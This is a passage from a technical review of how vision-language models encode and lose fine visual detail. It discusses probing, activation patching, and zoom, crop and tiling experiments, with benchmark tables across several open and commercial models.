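which is zero when blurring has no effect. Samples below 0.05 count as insensitive. They made up between 40% and 97% of the samples, depending on the model and benchmark.

The table shows the results by model for the 83 samples mentioned earlier, which were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B. It also shows how often the probes distinguished blurred images from clean ones on comparable samples where blurring did affect the answer.

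| Model | Probe, insensitive samples | Probe, sensitive samples | Top answer changed, insensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% | 89% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74% | 89% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 86% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 91% | 11% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75% | 88% | 8% |

Qwen3-VL's 2% is low because the samples were selected for how little its output changed on them. The other five models' answers also rarely changed, which is more informative because the samples weren't selected based on their outputs.

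The study subtracts the last column from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points. This overstates the difference, because a probe guessing at random would score 50%, while a model unaffected by the blur would change 0% of its answers. A probe would get the scores in the first column by detecting the blur in 44% to 58% of cases and guessing in the rest. Those detection rates are still far higher than the share of answers that changed.

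However, an unchanged answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual features, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, at 15% compared with 25% for the most sensitive fifth. The probe can also succeed by detecting the blur without recovering the detail.

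### How much detail was at risk

In the studies of lines, grids, counts and positions, probes on several kinds of encoder recovered details that the full models got wrong. This agrees with the estimate by Veikherman and colleagues that in most of the errors they examined, the detail was encoded but unused. Larger or newer language models often did better on the same tasks, as we'd expect if the information was already available to them.

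But most of these images had little fine detail for the encoder to lose. The shapes were sharp, in strong colours and on plain backgrounds, and many were at least as large as a patch. In a 12 by 12 grid, each cell was 43 pixels wide, or 2.7 patches. In the scatter plots, neighbouring positions could be up to 70 pixels apart in Llama's input, or five patches. The closest circles were an exception, with gaps of less than 3 pixels in the smallest images, but an encoder can still preserve a single high-contrast gap between two large shapes more easily than a line of small print.

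The 64 by 64 grids resemble small print more closely because each patch contains several details, and on these grids the probes missed between 27% and 45% of the cells. The car in the drone photo is 5.5 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, smaller than the grid's 8-pixel cells, and has much less contrast. Near-perfect probe scores on large, clean shapes therefore don't show that an encoder would preserve the car's number plate, even if it were still legible after resizing.

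## What a probe's success or failure proves

When a probe recovers a detail, the features contain it in a form that the probe can decode. The language model may still be unable to extract the detail, or may extract it without using it in its answer. A failed probe proves less, because a different probe might have recovered the detail.

### Why a probe can miss a detail

Averaging the features of all patches worked for the large, plain shapes in the line and circle tests. For a small object in a crowded picture, averaging can hide the object's detail before the probe is applied.

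In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this by keeping a SigLIP encoder frozen and changing only how the probe read the encoder's 729 patches. Each picture contains one target, a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle about as wide as a patch, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these share the target's colour and others its shape, but only the target combines one of the three colours with one of the two shapes. The probe has to name that combination.

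The "foveated" probe learns which patches to favour. If $x_i$ is the list of features for patch $i$, it computes a weighted average

$$z=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the score $s_i$ measures how well the patch matches a learned pattern. Nobody tells the probe where the target is. For comparison, the researchers also tried a plain average, the encoder's own summary of the image, and an "oracle" that averages only the patches covering the target.

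The probes were scored on pairs of pictures. In the second picture, the target's colour, shape or both are swapped with another object's, so the totals of each colour and shape stay the same. A probe that only counts colours and shapes would give the same answer twice and fail the pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs with both answers right. In the middle test, all objects are black and the target is only half a patch wide. The last test uses photos, and the answers are the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal.

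| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8 | 25 | 1 |
| Encoder's summary | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| Foveated | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Oracle | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |

Every readout was at least 99.6% accurate when the coloured target appeared alone, so the crowd of other objects caused the failures. If a change to the target affects $M$ of the $N$ patches, the plain average moves by only

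$$\Delta z\approx\frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x},$$

where $\overline{\Delta x}$ is the average change in the affected patches. A target that touches 4 of 729 patches moves the average by about 1/180 of that amount, while differences among the other objects move it much more.

A researcher who had tried only the plain average could have concluded that the encoder doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. On the photos, even the foveated probe missed information that the oracle found. The oracle's 33% is hard to interpret because some colour labels are wrong or ambiguous.

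### Why a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A powerful probe can score highly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word.

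They call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity".

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 units could have reached most of its score by recognising words and memorising their labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A small gap doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real labels, only that it could have. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control is also easier than real language in one respect: "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. (*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020)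 therefore describes the ideal solver of a control task as a pure memoriser.)

The same problem can arise with images. Suppose a probe is trained to read the first digit of a number plate, and the same 500 cars appear in both the training and the test photos. The probe could identify each car from its shape and colour and output the digit it learned for that car. A control task would assign each car a random digit, used in every photo of that car. If the probe predicts the random digits as well as the real ones, its score isn't evidence that the features contain the plate's first digit. Testing on new cars would avoid the problem. The coloured grids and Go boards were safer in this respect because the researchers chose the arrangements at random.

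A probe on the language model can also get the answer from the question. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object in a photo was relative to another. A probe on the language model's internal values distinguished "above" from "below" 94% of the time. The model's own answers were right 59% of the time with the photo and 60% with a plain grey image, so they didn't depend on the photo.

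Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe picked up the model's habit of answering "above". A fixed habit can't explain the probe's 94% accuracy, since always giving the more common answer would be correct only 69% of the time. The probe more likely picked up information from the words of the question, because a lamp is usually above a table. It may also have picked up information from the photo. Comparing the model's answers doesn't help separate these explanations, but running the same probe on grey images would.

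### Information that only some readers can use

Some details are in the features but in a form that a particular reader can't use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of readers $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes. A reader $f$ takes the features $X$ and gives each possible value of the detail $D$ a probability. The uncertainty that remains with the best reader in the class is

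$$H_{\mathcal V}(D\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](D)\big].$$

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best guess without the features:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to D)=H_{\mathcal V}(D\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(D\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, this equals Shannon's mutual information, the quantity in the data processing inequality. For a smaller class of readers, it can be much lower. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information as the original text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it.

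In a small example, two neighbouring patches are each red or blue with equal probability, and the detail is whether their colours match. The features $a$ and $b$ give the patches' colours, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. Together they determine the detail, so they contain 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

A linear probe computes $s(a,b)=w_1a+w_2b+c$ and should give a positive score for a match and a negative one otherwise. But whatever the weights,

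$$s(1,1)+s(0,0)=s(1,0)+s(0,1).$$

The scores can't be positive for both matches and negative for both mismatches. The probe can get three of the four cases right, but only by giving the correct answer in the fourth such a low probability that its average loss is no better than that of a 50:50 guess. Its usable information is therefore 0 bits. A probe with one hidden layer can compare the two colours and recover the full bit.

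Processing can create usable information, as decryption does, even though it can't create Shannon information. For example, a layer that compares two patches and outputs 1 for a match lets a linear probe read whether they match. Qwen2.5-VL's connector similarly made bird species easier to identify.

For a given question, a language model with fixed weights has only one way of reading the patches. If it never learned to compare them, it can't use the information they hold, even if the full bit is there. But a language model with dozens of layers might easily make the comparison where a linear probe fails.

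Calling a visual detail "absent" means that no possible decoder could recover it, which is a claim about Shannon information. A probe that succeeds on new data sets a lower bound on that information, but no number of failed probes sets an upper bound.

### Testing whether the model uses the detail

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the detail is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. To test whether they do, researchers change the model's internal values and check whether the answer changes.

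Pang and colleagues hid stones from their Go-board model by using their probe to choose tokens and then blocking the language model's attention to them. The model's count fell by the number of stones hidden. The success rate was lower with five stones, and they suggest this was because hiding so many tokens at once disturbed the model.

This is good evidence that the count depends on those tokens. But the researchers tested only their very small model, on boards it counts correctly, so the test doesn't show what the model does with the tokens on boards it miscounts. Hiding a token also removes everything in it, including anything the probe doesn't read.

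Activation patching replaces internal values instead of hiding them:

1. Run the model on one image and question, the donor, and save its internal values.
2. Run it on another image and question, the receiver.
3. At a chosen layer, replace the receiver's values at some token positions with the donor's, and let the later layers continue.
4. Check whether the answer changes as expected.

Some researchers measure smaller effects than a changed answer. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The receiver is a copy of the donor with noise added to all its visual tokens, and the effect of restoring one component is

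$$\text{IE}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}.$$

### A null result from patching

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used patching to test whether an answer that is readable in a model's middle layers affects its final answer. The test mainly used POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Instead of training a probe, Zhang used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a middle layer to find which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In 68% to 91% of errors, the correct answer was the top word in at least one middle layer.

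Zhang then patched those layers at one token position at a time. The donors were questions the model had answered correctly, and their correct answers were the opposite of the receiver's. The table gives the best result for any layer and position, with the upper end of its 95% interval.

| Model | Answers corrected | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
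| InternVL3-8B | 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

Patching single attention heads also had almost no effect, except for one head in InternVL3, where patching corrected 13 of 50 answers. Patching that head corrected 16 answers in a second sample, but random noise of the same size corrected 7, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance at that point.

Zhang concludes that the readable answer doesn't cause the final one, but the choice of donors greatly weakens this conclusion. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model wrongly says "no", the donor must be a case where "no" was correct and the model said "no". Copying in the donor's values then pushes the model towards "no", the answer it already gives, so we'd expect almost no corrections even from a layer that completely controlled the answer. Zhang chose opposite donors so that patching couldn't correct the model simply by transferring the donor's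 answer, but transferring the donor's answer is how patching usually shows that a layer matters.

The logit lens result also needs a control. When a model wrongly answered "no", a middle layer gave "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", a middle layer gave "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every question would produce the same pattern even if they contained no information about the image.

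Zhang cautions that the null result applies only to standard patching of whole layers and single heads. A finer method could reopen the question if it flipped at least 15% of answers at the relevant layers. One such method is path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another.

### Where to patch

The result of a patching experiment can depend on which token positions are patched. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced internal values with those from pictures of the same objects in their usual colours. This patching changed the answer from the pictured colour to the usual one in 0% to 1% of cases when applied only to the last token, and in 60% to 84% when applied to all tokens.

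The effect is large partly because replacing every token's values at a layer makes the later layers process the yellow banana instead. Comparing types of token is more informative. Patching the image tokens alone had most or all of the full effect in each of the nine models, while patching the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, so the colour was still in the image tokens at those layers. Zhang patched the first token, the last visual token and the last text token separately, so that test could have missed information spread across many visual tokens.

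Even patching every token that covers an object may not be enough to change a model's answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on the order of coloured squares. Patching the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but also patching the strips of background around them did so immediately.

Deleting the direction that a probe reads has a similar weakness. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of features that store a detail $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read the second. The model's accuracy may fall sharply or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, but neither result shows whether it needs $y$. In Jiang's tests on small sequence models without images, one model lost nearly a third of its accuracy after such a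 deletion, but a newly trained probe still recovered the detail perfectly.

A successful intervention can also be misleading. When Liao and colleagues amplified the "above or below" signal in Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy almost as much with a grey image, by 19 points instead of 21, so the gain is weak evidence that the model had unused visual knowledge. On questions about which object was in front, the model was right 31% of the time with the photo and 45% without it. The photo affected its answers but made them worse, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the model failed to use a detail.

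### Which evidence justifies which verdict

The simplest intervention is to change the detail in the image, as in the matched-pair test, and leave the model unchanged. If a probe can distinguish the two versions but the model's answers don't shift over many pairs, the detail isn't affecting the answers.

| Probe | Controls | Intervention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| not needed | the two versions give identical values at that stage | not needed | absent at that stage |
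| fails | any short of identical values | none, or no effect | no verdict |
| succeeds | missing, or the probe does as well without the image | any | no verdict on whether the image detail is encoded |
| succeeds | passed on new images | none, or a null from a method that hasn't worked on a known case | encoded, no verdict on use |
| succeeds | passed on new images | changing the detail leaves the answers the same, but works when the detail is enlarged | encoded but unused |
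| succeeds | passed on new images | changing the detail shifts the answers consistently | encoded and used, perhaps wrongly |

In practice, detail can be strictly judged "absent" mostly in the image the model sees. The probe and the intervention must also cover cases the model gets wrong. By this standard, the Go-board study shows that the small model's encoder kept the information about the stones on boards the model miscounted, and that the model used this information on boards it counted correctly. Zhang's results don't show whether the models used what they encoded.

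## Showing the model the same pixels again, larger

Patching requires access to a model's internal values. A simpler intervention is to crop the important part of a picture, enlarge it and ask the question again. This removes the background, gives the target more tokens and, if the service had shrunk the picture, supplies pixels that the model never received. A corrected answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had lacked the pixels it needed.

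*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that crops drawn by people helped more with small text in photos than with large text, and concluded that small size causes the errors. But cropping also removed the surroundings, so the improvement could come from enlarging the text, removing clutter, or both. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *HiDe*, that background interference is the main cause.

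### Eight ways to look again

Ge and colleagues separated these changes by keeping the model's first view of the image fixed and varying only the second. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on 191 V\* questions about small objects in photos, 844 ZoomBench questions about fine details, and 1,000 TextVQA questions about text in photos. They shrank the images by different amounts before the first view.

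They studied questions that a model got wrong from the whole image but right after a zoom. The benchmarks record where each target is, so the model didn't have to find it. For each failure, they rebuilt the seen image exactly and tried four kinds of second look, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Reuse.** The language model gets the region's visual tokens again, and the encoder doesn't run.
2. **Isolation.** The encoder processes the region again at the same size, either as a crop or with everything around it masked.
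3. **Enlargement.** The encoder processes an enlarged crop of the seen image, so the same pixels cover more tokens.
4. **New pixels.** The encoder processes a crop of the source image at that enlarged size.

Including variants and one control, there are eight looks. Each is paired with a sham that applies the same operation to a random region of the same size. A look counts as fixing a failure only if the model answers correctly and gives the correct answer a probability above 50%. Ge and colleagues assign each failure to the least demanding kind of look that fixes it when the sham does not.

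One V\* photo contains a purple bag. At a downsampling factor of 17, Qwen2.5-VL got the question about it wrong. Reusing the tokens didn't help, and neither did cropping the image the model saw without enlarging it, although the purple is visible in that crop. The model answered correctly when the same pixels were enlarged eightfold per side, so the image it saw did contain the colour.

Two other photos needed different fixes. Isolating the region was enough for a question about a dog. For a spider on a sail, the model answered "bird" until it received pixels from the source image.

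### How often each look works

The zoom fixed 2,753 failures. In 2,202 of them, the first look had at most half as many pixels as the source image, so the enlarged crops from the seen and source images differed. The table shows the percentage of these failures fixed by each look on V\* and ZoomBench, with the sham's percentage in brackets.

| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
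| Whole image plus the region's old tokens | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| Region's old tokens alone, new positions | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| Region's old tokens alone, original positions | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| Background masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Seen crop, same size | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Source crop, shrunk to that size | 20 (1) | 27 (4) | 22 (2) |
| Seen crop, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

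The sham controls are needed because almost any change to the input corrects some answers. Masking everything except a random region fixed 9% to 15% of the failures, even though it usually hides the target.

At a downsampling factor of 17, enlarging the pixels the model had already seen fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, while enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. The random-region figure is slightly too low because Ge and colleagues had already excluded failures that a random crop of the source image could fix. Such failures made up only 4% to 11% of a broader set of cases, so excluding them can't explain most of the difference.

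The next table assigns each failure to the fix that takes the least compute. Percentages are averaged over the models, excluding InternVL3 on TextVQA. The enlargement column is lower than the 47% to 73% above because looks that take less compute also fixed some of the failures that enlargement fixed.

| Questions | Downsampling factor | Reuse | Isolation | Enlargement | New pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
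| V\* | 17 | 13 | 22 | 42 | 23 |
| V\* | 4 | 24 | 29 | 35 | 12 |
| ZoomBench | 17 | 12 | 15 | 32 | 41 |
| ZoomBench | 4 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| TextVQA | 17 to 18 | 5 | 10 | 36 | 50 |
| TextVQA | 4 | 17 | 20 | 41 | 23 |

Models needed new pixels in 23% to 50% of cases at factor 17 and in 12% to 23% at factor 4. The pattern also holds when the questions are kept the same. Of the 304 failures on V\* and ZoomBench that a zoom could fix at both factors, 45% needed new pixels at factor 17 and 16% at factor 4.

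Text needed new pixels most often at factor 17. This makes sense because averaging can preserve the colour of a bag but merges the strokes of a letter. The test also enlarged text by only 3.0 to 3.4 times per side, compared with 7 to 8 times for V\* targets.

### How much larger

Ge and colleagues then varied the enlargement. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-VL's failures fixed by showing each region at 1 to 16 times its width in the first look. The first look had a downsampling factor of about 17 by area, so the region reaches its original size at about 4 times that width.

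| Questions and pixels | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*, seen pixels | 13 | 54 | 62 | 72 | 69 |
| V\*, source pixels | 13 | 51 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| TextVQA, seen pixels | 5 | 36 | 49 | 47 | 38 |
| TextVQA, source pixels | 6 | 71 | 97 | 95 | 94 |

For objects, the benefit of enlarging pixels the model had already seen levelled off at 6 to 12 times per side across the three models. This takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens, so it is practical only for a small region. For text, 4 times was enough, and larger copies eventually made the results worse.

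Enlarging the source pixels even beyond their original size improved results. On V\* and ZoomBench, increasing the enlargement from 4× to 8× fixed another 8% to 27% of the failures, although the larger copy contained no extra detail.

Between 68% and 94% of the failures at the strongest downsampling can be fixed without new pixels, if success with any enlargement or any look that takes less compute counts as a fix. This range is somewhat high because each failure gets many chances to be fixed. Even a random region fixed 2% to 14% of failures at some enlargement. For Qwen2.5-VL on text, no single enlargement of the pixels the model had already seen fixed more than about half of the failures, but 65% were fixable at one size or another. A developer who has to choose one size in advance would therefore fix fewer failures than the range suggests.

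### Why a larger copy can help

Enlarging an image adds no Shannon information. Let $D$ be the detail, $S$ the seen image, $B$ the box around the target and $U$ the enlarged crop. Software computes $U$ from $S$ and $B$ alone, so

$$I(D;S,B,U)=I(D;S,B).$$

The box itself can give the model information, because people drew it while looking at the source image. It shows the model where to look, and for some questions its size or position could hint at the answer.

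The language model receives tokens instead of pixels. If $V_1$ is the first set of tokens and $V_2$ the tokens from the enlarged crop, then

$$I(D;V_1)\le I(D;V_1,V_2)\le I(D;S,B).$$

The second set can therefore supply a detail that was in the seen image but was dropped by the encoder or connector the first time. Even if $V_1$ already contained the detail, enlargement can increase usable information by putting the detail in a form the language model can read. A successful enlargement doesn't show which happened.

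The coloured grids that Zhang and colleagues used in Grid2Matrix suggest how a second encoding could recover a detail that the first one missed. Probes missed many cells when each patch contained four cells, but none when each cell filled a whole patch. Cropping a quarter of the denser grid and enlarging the crop to twice its width would give each cell its own patch without adding any detail.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that much of the benefit arises in the encoder. Thapa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dragonfly*, trained three models that differed in how they processed images:

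- One received each image at 336 by 336 pixels, as 576 tokens.
- Another received the same small image enlarged to 672 by 672 and cut into four crops. The researchers averaged the crops' tokens in groups of four, so the language model again got 576.
- The last did the same with an image resized directly from the source, which kept more detail.

| Benchmark | Small image | Small image enlarged | Source image |
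|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photos (TextVQA) | 40.0 | 57.4 | 61.2 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 21.6 | 52.4 | 56.6 |

Enlarging the small image gave 82% of the total gain on TextVQA and 88% on ChartQA. The number of tokens reaching the language model stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from encoding the picture in larger pieces.

Training may explain why encoders need enlarged images. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) enlarged small printed numbers by up to 5.5 times without adding detail. Most of the five older models they tested read the larger copies better. Qwen-VL-Chat, the exception, had trained on a large set of artificial text images and read the small numbers about as well as the large ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary captions mostly describe the main objects in a picture, so models get little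 practice with small ones.

### The background as a rival explanation

Liu and colleagues enlarged whole V\* images, without cropping them, for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Accuracy didn't rise consistently, and on questions about several objects it sometimes fell. When they masked more and more of the background at a fixed image size, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Trimming the blank areas raised it further, while adding more blank space lowered it.

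Enlarging a whole image also enlarges the background, so the target remains the same fraction of what the model has to search. This experiment therefore doesn't show that extra tokens on the target are useless. The masking test doesn't isolate the effect of distraction either, because the researchers used the benchmark's boxes to decide what to keep, so masking also revealed where the target was.

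Ge and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations apply, depending on how much detail remained in the first look. At factor 17, enlarging the seen crop fixed many more failures than isolating it. At factor 2.8, reuse or isolation was enough to fix 71% of InternVL3's V\* failures, the other 29% needed enlargement, and none needed new pixels. Near full size, a zoom adds few or no pixels, but it still raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on V\* by 11 to 15 percentage points.

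Reusing tokens from the first pass worked least often when that pass was coarse, and another method has a similar limit. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that directs a model's attention to the target while it answers. It corrected some errors but barely helped with extremely small targets, mainly when an image had only about 576 tokens. The study attributes this to tokens that had already lost the detail, although the language model may also have been unable to use the detail that remained.

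### When the model has to find the region

Ge and colleagues' main figures apply only when the model is given the region to look at. At factor 17, the models' own boxes contained the centre of the target for 19% to 62% of questions. Of the failures for which a model drew a box, 33% to 78% remained wrong after every look using that box, even when the crop came from the source image.

The figures also cover only failures that zooming can fix. On ZoomBench, accuracy never exceeded 56% even with a crop of the correct region, so many errors had some other cause or needed more help than one crop provides. Zooming also turned 3 to 53 correct answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, benchmark and image size. On full-size TextVQA images, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by only about 2 points and left Qwen3-VL's almost unchanged. All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger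 ones may find regions better or need less enlargement.

Ge and colleagues recommend first enlarging the pixels the model has already seen, then fetching new ones only if it remains unsure. At factor 17, this kept 81% to 98% of the fixes on V\* and ZoomBench while fetching new pixels for 36% to 68% of the failures. But it ran the encoder 36% to 68% more often than going straight to the source image, because many failures needed two extra looks. This approach makes sense when new pixels are hard to fetch, for example from a remote camera, but a user who already has the source file can crop that instead.

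### Tiles and two-step zoom

Commercial models gain from zooming even without help finding the region. For their 601 questions about large photos, Vohra and Xu tried two methods that work through any image service:

- **Tiles.** The model receives an overview followed by four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original.
- **Two-step zoom.** The model sees the photo and names the region it needs. It then receives an overview and a crop of that region from the original, with a margin.

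The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Whole photo | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The large gains for the OpenAI models come mostly from avoiding rejections, since the service rejected 215 of the whole photos. Sol already scored 79.0% on the whole photos the service accepted.

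The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles. It worked better here than the self-drawn boxes did for the small open models, probably because the models here are stronger and the crops were generous, each at least 512 pixels wide with an extra 20% on every side. Sending the whole photo at Gemini's highest resolution setting helped much less, adding 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash.

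Tiles helped even when the service had not shrunk the photo. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, they added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photos that the service shrank, they added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet.

For the full-size photos, tiles couldn't add any new pixels. Vohra and Xu suggest that the tiles helped because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo. But they describe only cutting the tiles, not enlarging them, so the object probably had no more tokens in a tile than in the whole photo. If so, the gain more likely came from each tile containing less to search, or from the object appearing twice. Close-ups may also have made the models less likely to choose "can't tell", which always counted as wrong.

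Deciding when to zoom is harder than zooming. Vohra and Xu tried a rule that used the eye exam to predict whether a detail 16 pixels tall would survive. Under this rule, Claude and Gemini received at least 96% of the photos whole and scored 11 to 14 points lower than they did with tiles. The typical target in the V\* questions was 36 pixels across its shorter side, well above the rule's limit, yet tiles still helped. Evidently, a size at which models can read printed text is not enough for them to recognize an object in a busy scene.

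Claude's own replies were a better guide to when tiles were needed. Using tiles only when Claude replied that it couldn't tell, or gave a confidence below 70, scored within 1.4 points of always using them and used 62% to 70% as many tokens. For Gemini, which is more often confident when it is wrong, the same rule scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than always using tiles.

### Changing the answer without changing the content

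A larger copy of an image can correct a model's answer, but it can also make a correct answer wrong. Schild and de Melo tested this in *Can't Find Waldo* on 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. They enlarged whole images by interpolation or surrounded them with white space, neither of which adds detail. People who compared a sample of the images judged that the changes rarely affected the content needed for the answer.

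The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over several image sizes, for six of the ten models. The padded images are centred.

| Model | Padding along one dimension | Padding along both | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79 | 85 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84 | 87 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 57 | 72 | 78 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72 | 67 | 75 |
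| Pixtral 12B | 52 | 71 | 89 |

Wrong answers also became right. Schild and de Melo report scores of 29% to 49% for this and conclude that a substantial share of errors comes from how the models divide images into tokens. But judging from other figures in the study, a typical change corrected only 9% to 20% of wrong answers. The higher scores may include questions that the model got right at any of several sizes. The study also has no sham changes for comparison and no correction for guessing, and on a yes-or-no question any switch from a wrong answer gives the right one. In tests by Ge and colleagues, even irrelevant changes, used as shams, corrected some answers.

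Besides lost pixels, Schild and de Melo propose three causes for the instability: patch boundaries, position encoding and diluted attention.

Moving an image changes where the patch edges cut it. For models that don't resize images, placing the original in the top-left corner of the white canvas keeps the cuts in the same places, while centring it can shift them. With padding along both dimensions, all ten models did worse with the top-left position than with centring, the opposite of what we would expect if shifted cuts were the main problem. Schild and de Melo attribute this to a preference for centred content, which could hide a smaller effect of the cuts.

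*How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) gives better evidence that small shifts matter. The researchers shifted images of text in 2-pixel steps within one 16-pixel patch and had DeepSeek-OCR read them. At moderately high text densities, nearly every badly misread image had a position where the errors almost disappeared. Picking the best of many positions exaggerates the benefit of shifting, but the result shows that the text was still legible in the image the model received.

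In the number-reading tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, most models did better when a vertical patch edge cut through the number. The number then covers two patches instead of one, so the cut may help in the same way as enlarging the number. In the coloured grids, by contrast, probes did best on cells entirely inside a patch. Alignment clearly affects the results, but no simple rule predicts whether a cut will help.

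A model encodes each patch's position, and images with unusual proportions can produce combinations of positions that were rare in training. Schild and de Melo offer this explanation because padding along only one dimension did extra harm in nine of the ten models. Developers also treat unusual proportions as a difficulty. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes an encoder whose position method handles images more than 200 times as long as they are wide.

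The padding test doesn't isolate position encoding, because changing an image's proportions can also change how a model resizes it or cuts it into tiles. The gap was large for Llama and Pixtral but at most about 1 point for the two Qwen2.5-VL models. A direct test would change the recorded positions and leave the image alone. Ge and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They gave the language model a region's old tokens with either new or original positions, and the results differed by less than 2 points. That test covered small regions and left the encoder's positions unchanged, so it provides little evidence about very long images.

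The extra tokens don't seem to cause the damage just by drawing attention away from the target. Padding and interpolation to the same size create about the same number of tokens, but their effects differed. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 87% of its correct answers with padding and 68% with interpolation, while Pixtral kept more with interpolation.

Schild and de Melo also present maps of a small Qwen model's attention spreading into the blank areas. They chose images that the model had started answering wrongly, so the maps don't show whether attention spreads less when the answer stays right. In another test, replacing irrelevant content with white improved every model, which suggests that distracting content matters more than the number of tokens.

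In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers resized images 1,024 pixels wide to widths from 128 to 2,048. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Only the step from 1,024 to 2,048 adds tokens without restoring detail, so only that step tests for dilution. Accuracy did not clearly drop there, which counts against a strong effect. The best evidence for some dilution remains Liu and colleagues' finding that trimming blank space raised accuracy and adding it lowered accuracy.
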